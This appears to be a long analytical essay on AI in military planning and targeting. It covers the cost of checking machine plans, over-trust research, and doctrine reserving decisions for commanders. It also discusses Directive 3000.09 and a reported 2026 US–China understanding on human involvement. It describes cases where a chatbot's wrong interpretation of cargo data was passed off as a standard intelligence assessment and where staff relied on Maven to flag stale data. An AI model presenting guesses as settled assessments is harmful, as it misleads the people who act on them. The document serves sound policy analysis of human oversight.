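In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, the best software planned much better than people did, and only about three in every 100 of its plans were bad. A reviewer who catches most of those but also rejects one good plan in ten will throw out about ten good plans to stop two or three bad ones. Officers would do better to let software check limits such as fuel and timing. But officers also know things that the trial didn't score, such as what the plan is for and which roads the convoys use, and when checking those they are more like the people classifying birds.

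### Whether language models make their users "linear"

Some researchers fear that regular use of AI weakens the reasoning people need to check its output. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (March 2026) quotes an email from Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, saying that language models "often enforce a linear, 'Chain-of-Thought' reasoning style". According to the article, this explicit, step-by-step style could discourage experienced analysts from using intuition to spot rare exceptions.

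The email is based on *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of other people's research that Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani first released in 2025. The review says, more cautiously than the email, that the wide use of chain-of-thought prompting "may disincentivize" abstract, intuitive or associative styles of reasoning. It reports no experiment in which people's reasoning became more linear, and it lists the lack of long-term studies as an open question. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody seems to have tested it on military analysts.

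The review cites related studies. In one, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas were more alike. Other researchers found that people were less creative when they brought in a model early, and that people who wrote an essay themselves before consulting a model stayed more engaged with the task. These findings matter for checking plans because staff members who all have similar ideas will tend to miss the same fault.

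Two other studies in the Defense One article are more directly about checking. One, from the Wharton School, describes "cognitive surrender". Most users accepted the AI's answers even when these were incorrect, according to SOFX's *Researchers Say AI Triggers ‘Cognitive Surrender’ as Users Abandon Critical Thinking* (2026). The other, from Princeton, found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth, much as showing them only evidence for what they already believed would. An officer who asks a chatbot whether a plan is sound may get this kind of reassurance.

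### What checking costs

Checking plans takes time, which reduces the advantage of fast drafting. Suppose a plan takes g minutes to generate and c minutes to check, and a share v of plans are usable. A staff then needs an average of 1/v attempts to get a usable plan, which takes (g + c) / v minutes. The table uses figures from DASH 3, where the best software took 1 minute to generate a plan and 97% of its plans were usable, compared with 19 minutes and 48% for people.

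| Minutes of checking per plan | Software, minutes per usable plan | People, minutes per usable plan | Software's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 39.6 | 38 to 1 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 50.0 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 60.4 | 5 to 1 |
| 30 | 32.0 | 102.1 | 3 to 1 |
| 60 | 62.9 | 164.6 | 2.6 to 1 |

As checking takes longer, drafting time matters less and the advantage approaches 0.97 / 0.48, or about 2 to 1. If checking takes ten minutes, software that drafts in one second instead of one minute saves only about a minute per usable plan. Cutting the check to five minutes saves more than five minutes per usable plan.

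The formula assumes that the staff makes plans one at a time and discards a bad plan instead of repairing it. It also assumes the checker never misses a fault or rejects a good plan, and that human and software plans take equally long to check. The last assumption favours the software, because people already know how their own plan works, so they should need less time to check it. If a team needed no time to check its own plan, the software would lose its advantage once its plans took about 37 minutes each to check. This case is extreme, because a team whose plans fail half the time should check them too.

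If a checker catches 80% of bad plans, about 18% of the human plans that pass are still bad, compared with 0.6% of the best tool's. With no checking, 3% of the best tool's plans would be bad. By the trial's measure, its unchecked plans would therefore be safer than human plans that had passed the check.

The 97% covers only the faults the Air Force counted. A false assumption that the scoring left out, such as that the road is empty, doesn't lower the figure, so a staff can't learn its real value of v from a trial. Faults may also cluster. If the database overstates one bridge's weight limit, every plan that uses the bridge fails, and trying again doesn't help.

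### Verification at speed in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance, so 86 seconds isn't the time anyone spent on each one. The same day, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, most of them children, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A later UN mission counted 157 dead.

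On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington called *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the witnesses' main warning was that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented US Central Command, which ran the campaign, or Palantir, which makes Maven. The hearing recorded a well-founded worry but couldn't establish how anyone had verified the targets.

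The firmest evidence concerns the site. Satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated the school from a neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the school had its own website. Anyone who looked at recent images or searched for the school's name could have found that the record was out of date.

The only account of what went wrong inside the military comes from unnamed officials, who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays their account that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection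 staff. Some Central Command personnel also reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the failure.

If this account is right, the staff thought the software was doing a check that its maker says it was never meant to do. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

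AI's role in choosing the school is still unsettled. Former military officials blamed people for giving Maven outdated data. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, and says the inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October. No public evidence shows that software decided on the strike by itself. A person who approved the strike based on the old record would have been in the loop without preventing it.

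*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes another case from the same war, in which an intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's anonymous sources, as summarised in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, an analyst used a chatbot to interpret information about the cargo, then used AI again to put the result into the standard format for intelligence reports. Armed troops were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying information and found that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. Three senators have asked for investigations of both incidents, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes the failures.

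A check caught the error here, but only at the last moment. The standard format probably made the error harder to catch, because it made a chatbot's guess look just like an experienced analyst's assessment. Dehghani described the same problem to Defense One, arguing that model-written text removes signals about who the author is that readers need to judge a report.

### Remedies for over-trust

The best-supported remedy is for people to think before they see the machine's answer. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend it, and the research on essays and early use of models also supports it. However, the Pacific team had also started without Donovan, so delay alone isn't enough. The team also needs to have written something down to compare with the machine's plan.

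Writing a full human plan would use up much of the time the software saves. Listing the limits any plan must stay within, such as fuel, transport and who else needs the road, might take five minutes. With ten minutes of checking, a usable machine plan would then take about 16 minutes instead of 11, still far less than the 60 for a human one. Such a list would probably have exposed Donovan's mistake at once.

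Training planners on the tools' failures has weaker support. Wilcox and Metcalf want them to "break" models in training so that they see the limits before using the tools in operations. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little familiarity can raise reliance before greater knowledge reduces it. A one-hour introduction that shows only what a tool does well might leave officers at the point where reliance peaks. It would be better to give them plausible plans with known faults and count how many they find. A headquarters could keep doing this after training by planting occasional faults in its drafts during exercises and measuring the share that its checkers miss.

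The captains of the 101st want a named validator for each type of product. This addresses a different failure, in which everyone believes somebody else has done the check. At Minab, someone apparently noticed the change, but nobody had the job of getting it into the targeting database. Naming a validator helps only if that person has time to look and the authority to stop the plan. An officer who has to validate 300 options in an hour will sign them without checking. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also want commanders to record the reasoning behind their decisions, which would at least show afterwards whether anyone had questioned the software.

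A machine is a promising critic because it doesn't get tired and can compare every line of a plan with its sources. After the Minab strike became known, Palantir reportedly built tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Such a tool might have noticed a playground in the images of a supposed military site. But it needs independent information, because a model that reads only the plan and the old database will find that they agree. Asking it "Is this plan sound?" also invites agreement. A more specific question, such as "What would have to be true for the reserve to arrive in 40 minutes?", produces a list that officers can check.

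A machine critic also gives the staff a new reason to check plans less carefully themselves. Some people at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven to warn them of problems when that was not its task, and they would have had better reason to trust a tool built to do so. When a critic reports no faults, the staff should therefore give that result very little weight until they have tested how often it misses real ones.

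## What doctrine and policy reserve for human judgement

A commander can have a section chief or a program check a plan, but US Army doctrine reserves some decisions for the commander, however good the checking is. Planning software doesn't fit very well under either this doctrine or Pentagon policy on AI and human judgement. The Army wrote the doctrine to divide work between a commander and a human staff, and the Pentagon policy grew mostly out of worries about weapons.

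### The art of command and the science of control

ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), divides a commander's work into the art of command and the science of control. The art of command is the skilful use of authority through decisions and leadership. The science of control is the regulation of forces by fact and measurement. It covers both the calculations in detailed planning and legal limits such as the rules of engagement. The manual describes command as more art than science because command needs judgement and depends on actions that, it assumes, only human beings can perform.

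Command is also personal, because the Army gives authority to an individual and never to a group. Commanders can delegate authority to subordinates, including their staff, but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use that authority, and a battalion commander who misuses it can lose command of the battalion. But nobody can hold a program to account, so all the responsibility stays with the people who chose it and used it.

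Mission command assumes that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle. In April 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant wrote to General William T. Sherman that he wanted the enemy army under Joseph E. Johnston broken up and the South's war resources damaged. Grant left the method to Sherman and asked only to see the plan. Sherman promised in his reply to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. This promise followed from Grant's aim of having all the Union armies work together, and it showed that Sherman understood the campaign's purpose.

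How much freedom commanders give subordinates depends on the operation. They control an air assault tightly because many units must act in exact sequence, whereas a pursuit offers subordinates many chances for initiative. Software that keeps timetables consistent should therefore help most with tightly sequenced operations such as air assaults.

### Decisions that stay with the commander

Under ADP 5-0, the commander drives planning and the staff supports it. Captains from the 101st, writing for the Modern War Institute, take this to mean that the commander leads conceptual planning, selects the decisive operation (the part of a plan that directly accomplishes the mission), and accepts risk.

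The table combines this with ADP 6-0 and applies it to the invented brigade that has to hold a river for three days.

| Decision | What the commander does | In the river defence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Writes it personally | States that the river matters only until the force behind it is in position |
| Decisive operation | Chooses the part of the plan that accomplishes the mission | Makes the defence of the northern crossing decisive |
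| Risk | Decides how much to accept, and where | Leaves the southern crossing thinly held |
| Approval | Chooses the COA and signs the order | Signs the plan that puts the reserve in the north |
| Delegation | Decides what subordinates may decide | Lets a battalion commander blow up a bridge without asking |

The commander's intent, in the first row, is the only item that the doctrine requires commanders to write themselves. The manual quotes Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, as saying that he never wrote an operation order during the war because someone on his staff could always do it better, but that he did draft one short paragraph of each order, the intention. Having software draft the rest of a brigade's order follows Slim's practice with his staff, but having it draft the intent breaks the rule, even if the commander reads and signs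 the draft.

It is sensible to have commanders write the statement of purpose themselves. Writing a short one forces them to decide what the operation is for, which is most of the difficulty in an ill-structured problem. A commander who only edits a fluent draft can skip that decision.

The Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, apparently still had no chapter on AI in mid-2026, judging by the captains' statement then that it would eventually need one. Gallitelli had also called for doctrine to adapt. FM 3-0, *Operations* (2022), comes closest to addressing AI, with a general warning that leaders shouldn't rely too much on technology that may not be available. It also directs commanders to concentrate on "the decisions only they can make", but doesn't list them.

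### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to a Department of Defense summary, it requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each weapon must also have been shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona adds that the directive's procedures limit where forces can use such weapons and ensure that people can stop them (Gallego (2026)).

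Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate levels", as the Arms Control Association pointed out after the revision. A report to Congress, cited in E-International Relations (2022), found that the department deliberately left the term vague to allow flexibility, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. The crew of a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles has seconds to make a judgement, while the operator of a drone searching a town for one vehicle may have an hour. The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported in 2023, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

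Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a department official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But a weapon that a person only supervises could satisfy the directive's wording about appropriate judgement with no one in the loop.

The larger gap for command is that the directive covers only autonomous functions in weapon systems. It applies to a munition that circles over the river and picks its own target, but not to a program that recommends putting the brigade's reserve in the north, although a mistake about the reserve could kill far more people. The program would still fall under the AI ethics principles that the department adopted in 2020. The captains cite these as requiring AI to be traceable, reliable and governable,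 with people accountable for its use. The principles are useful standards for buying and testing software, but they don't identify any planning decision that a commander has to make personally.

Some software is also hard to classify. A tool that ranks targets for a commander is nominally a planning aid, but if the commander always approves its top choices, the tool is in effect choosing the targets. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

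### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that companies selling it AI models must allow "any lawful use" of them. The policy implied that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Under this policy, only law, directives and doctrine, not supplier contracts, can reserve decisions for people.

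On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego objected to the short timetable and asked how the department would limit the risks to American and allied troops. In his letter, he also asked about any change that would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The rewrite was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

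In April the Pentagon approved a revised manual on joint targeting, which is how the US armed forces together decide what to fire at. The department hasn't published the manual, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages moving from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

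At least one manual in force now discusses AI, though it covers targeting rather than planning as a whole. Its phrase "may require" is a forecast and does not authorise anything. Still, staffs train on manuals, and this one describes human approval as the present arrangement, which may not last. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the statement leaves open which decisions are critical and who classifies them. Moving a brigade's reserve is surely a critical decision, but choosing which of 25,000 drone reports reach the commander may not seem like one, even though it affects where the reserve goes.

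Congress could settle some of this by law. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

### Britain, NATO and China

British policy has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's non-binding Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), explores how forces might combine people and machines and predicts that doing this well will bring military advantage. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is binding and covers AI throughout British defence, including programs that draft COAs as well as weapons. It deals mainly with who is accountable for a system and whether its users understand it, rather than which planning decisions belong to a commander.

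In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI. These call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility, but "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as it is in Pentagon policy. US and NATO doctrine on command are similar. ADP 6-0 implements a NATO agreement on the command of allied land forces, and in the alliance's planning sequence the staff frames the problem before the commander gives initial guidance.

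Chinese doctrine is harder to describe from outside. According to Warrior Maven, US Army intelligence analysts think China may favour the science of war at the expense of the art, meaning intuition and human judgement. SOFREP's *Intel sees huge dichotomy separating US, Chinese concepts of AI in warfare* identifies the source of this assessment as a US Army report on large-scale combat between 2024 and 2034. The assessment may be biased, since armies tend to see their own officers as more creative than a rival's, but it fits Chinese procurement documents that describe decision software as a way to compensate for weak commanders. Chinese commanders also share authority with a political commissar and a Communist Party committee, so the American idea that command belongs to one person doesn't fully apply to them.

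Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes Bessent saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. As reported there, Xi's remark is about AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions.

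VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes Bessent's account. The account's two halves also differ in scope, since "any military decisions" would include a supply timetable, while "major" operations would leave out most of what a brigade does. "Involved" could describe a commander who wrote the intent and argued over every course of action, or one who only pressed a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits reserving certain decisions for humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

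### Whether mission command survives machine staff work

Wilcox and Metcalf think that uncritical use of AI in headquarters threatens mission command, which depends on trust, shared understanding and initiative. They write that a good staff officer "owns" a problem, because a person will have to brief the plan and soldiers' lives depend on it. If AI agents write the estimates and the plan, the officer briefs conclusions he or she did not reach, and the commander may end up responsible for a process that nobody in the room can explain. An army could perfect the science of control this way while its commanders get worse at the art of command. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to stop and work without AI if they notice that they no longer understand the plan.

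Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, take nearly the opposite view. They see mission command as an uneven flow of information, in which detailed data go up from the field and short guidance comes down. More information improves people's decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, so a headquarters that passes everything on harms its units. They propose using AI first to turn raw reports and images into linked records, and then to extract only what each level of command needs. A platoon leader might get an analysis of the ground ahead, and a brigade staff might get a set of refined options. With less to read, each would decide faster within the commander's intent.

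The captains of the 101st support the same position with a simpler argument, that the hours AI saved went into understanding the fight.

Matei and Reed's evidence is mostly about speed. For example, they report that Maven cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. Faster processing doesn't show that subordinates understood their commander's intent any better or took more initiative. Their proposal also conflicts in one respect with ADP 6-0, under which commanders should send information to the lowest possible level so that subordinates can judge for themselves.

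The Battle of Midway, which FM 3-0 uses to illustrate initiative, shows what an information filter might leave out. On 4 June 1942 Lieutenant Commander Clarence McClusky led American dive bombers to where they expected to find the Japanese carriers, but the sea was empty. Out of radio contact and low on fuel, he kept searching, spotted a single Japanese destroyer and followed it to the fleet. His dive bombers and another squadron, which arrived by chance at the same moment, fatally damaged three carriers. A filter that gave pilots only the information their mission required, the position of the carriers, might well have left out the destroyer.

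Matei and Reed acknowledge another risk of giving senior commanders better information. A general who can watch every platoon on a screen will want to direct it. Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff from 1857, warned that commanders who keep intervening take on other people's work and end up with more than they can do.

Fast drafting by AI creates a less obvious version of the same problem. Under ADP 6-0, an order should contain only what subordinates need to act together, and should leave the method to them. A staff that has to type every paragraph has a good reason to leave things out. A model can fill in every annex in minutes, so battalions get longer orders that leave them fewer decisions.

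An exercise could test both sides' predictions. According to the U.S. Army manual, soldiers two levels down should easily remember and understand the commander's intent. An observer could ask company commanders to state the brigade commander's intent in their own words, with and without AI in the brigade's staff, and compare the length of the orders. Until someone does this, the best guide is Fort Polk, where officers built the plan at the map and argued it through themselves before any tool wrote it up. That is some reason to think mission command can survive machine drafting, but it is little evidence about what happens when agents do the arguing as well.

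### Whether control passes before the final decision

Most rules on human control apply to the moment when a person gives approval. An article in E-International Relations argues that this misunderstands decisions, which are the output of a process rather than single events. It compares the process to a recipe, in which replacing nutmeg with chilli powder changes the taste of the dish. If software helps to collect the information, sort it and list the options, the commander has lost some control before anyone asks for approval.

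Army planning shows this clearly because staffs prepare many decisions in advance. A decision point is a place and time at which the commander expects to make a key choice. The staff lists each one in a table with the events that should trigger it and the actions then available. In the river defence, an entry might give the commander the choice of sending the reserve north or holding it if enemy bridging equipment passes the road junction. During the battle, a program compares incoming reports with the table and alerts the commander when they match. The commander then chooses freely between the two actions, but somebody has already chosen the junction, somebody has left out a third action, such as blowing up the road, and the program has classified the vehicles in a blurred image as carrying bridges.

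Peter Layton, a fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a bias that could enter in this way. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, he shares Gallitelli's worry that software gives more weight to what it can count, and applies it to styles of warfare. Manoeuvre warfare tries to surprise enemy commanders so badly that they lose the will to resist, which no sensor measures. Positional warfare makes the enemy attack prepared defences and lose more equipment and people than it can replace. This suits a computer well because losses can be counted. Layton therefore expects headquarters that use such software to drift towards attrition without anyone choosing it.

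Layton offers two cases. Ukraine's forces made growing use of the Delta command system in 2023, the year the war became largely positional. Layton calls a link between the two conceivable but unprovable, and minefields and drones explain the change at least as well. The other case is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify people it believed were linked to Hamas. Low-ranking fighters were easier to find than commanders, so they came to dominate the lists, and officers often approved a name after about 20 seconds. The mechanism is more convincing in this case because, although people approved each target, the software shaped the campaign by listing those who were easiest to find.

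Software doesn't introduce the problem, because commanders have never seen unprocessed facts. ADP 6-0 describes a chain in which staffs process data into information and analyse information into knowledge, and commanders and staffs then apply judgement to reach understanding. A human intelligence officer also leaves things out and has favourite options. But software changes the problem in two ways. A commander can ask the intelligence officer why the third action is missing, and usually knows from experience what that officer tends to overlook. Human staffs also differ in what they miss, whereas an army that installs one program in every headquarters exposes them all to the same omissions.

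Another reply is that commanders also exercise control at the beginning. Commanders who write their own intent, and who say how they will judge courses of action before any software proposes one, have already limited what the process can produce. This works as long as the software follows those criteria and the commander can see what it rejected. A rule could require the commander to set the criteria first and the software to keep a list of discarded options with the reason for each. Such a rule would do more for human control than requiring another signature at the end. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement includes one.

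### Whether a human step is a handicap

American doctrine calls for commanders to decide faster than the enemy can react, as The Lightning Press' *ADP 5-0, The Operations Process (July 2019)* explains. It also calls for them to exercise judgement, which takes time. The April targeting manual's remark about completely autonomous systems includes the argument that an army that waits for a person to decide will always be late if its enemy lets machines decide. Liao says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

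The wait for approval matters less when the rest of the response takes longer. Suppose a program spots the attack on the river and drafts an order in one minute, and the commander takes five minutes to approve it. The reserve needs 10 minutes to get moving and 40 to drive to the crossing, so it arrives after 56 minutes. Without the commander's approval, it would arrive after 51 minutes, or 9% sooner. For a ship with 90 seconds before a missile hits, a 30-second approval takes a third of the available time. The argument is therefore strong for missile defence and rather weak for most ground manoeuvre, where moving trucks and tanks takes most of the time.

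If four headquarters in a row each needed five minutes to approve, the reserve would take 71 minutes, and the approvals would account for 28% of that. The Army's existing remedy is to let the brigade commander decide alone, which brings the total back to 56 minutes and keeps a person in the process.

The French army lost to a faster enemy in May 1940 partly because its doctrine of "methodical battle" relied on close control by senior officers and on good communications. On the river Meuse, the Germans gained their speed by delegating to people, expecting commanders to act on their own initiative and lead from the front.

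The same campaign shows that quick local decisions can disrupt the wider force. During the approach march through the Ardennes, some German commanders ignored their assigned routes, and the columns began to jam on the narrow roads. On the second day General von Kleist, who commanded the armoured group, warned that he would punish such independent decisions with death if things got worse. Software agents that each react instantly to their own unit's situation could cause the same sort of jam even sooner.

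A commander can also make the judgement in advance by authorising software to act when certain conditions hold, which keeps the response fast. This is reasonable for a ship's defences, because a fast object on a collision course is almost always a missile. It is much riskier for the brigade's reserve, because an enemy could set it moving with a feint.

None of this proves that a human step is harmless. The Air Force's trials measured how fast crews and software produced plans but did not test whether the faster side won. There is also little evidence on the opposite danger, that AI errors could start or escalate a war. Liao notes a lack of concrete scenarios showing how this could happen and wants governments to develop them first.

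The handicap would disappear if both sides kept a person in the process, which is a good reason to want the Shenzhen understanding in writing. Compliance would still be very hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from outside whether a general considered an order or signed it unread.
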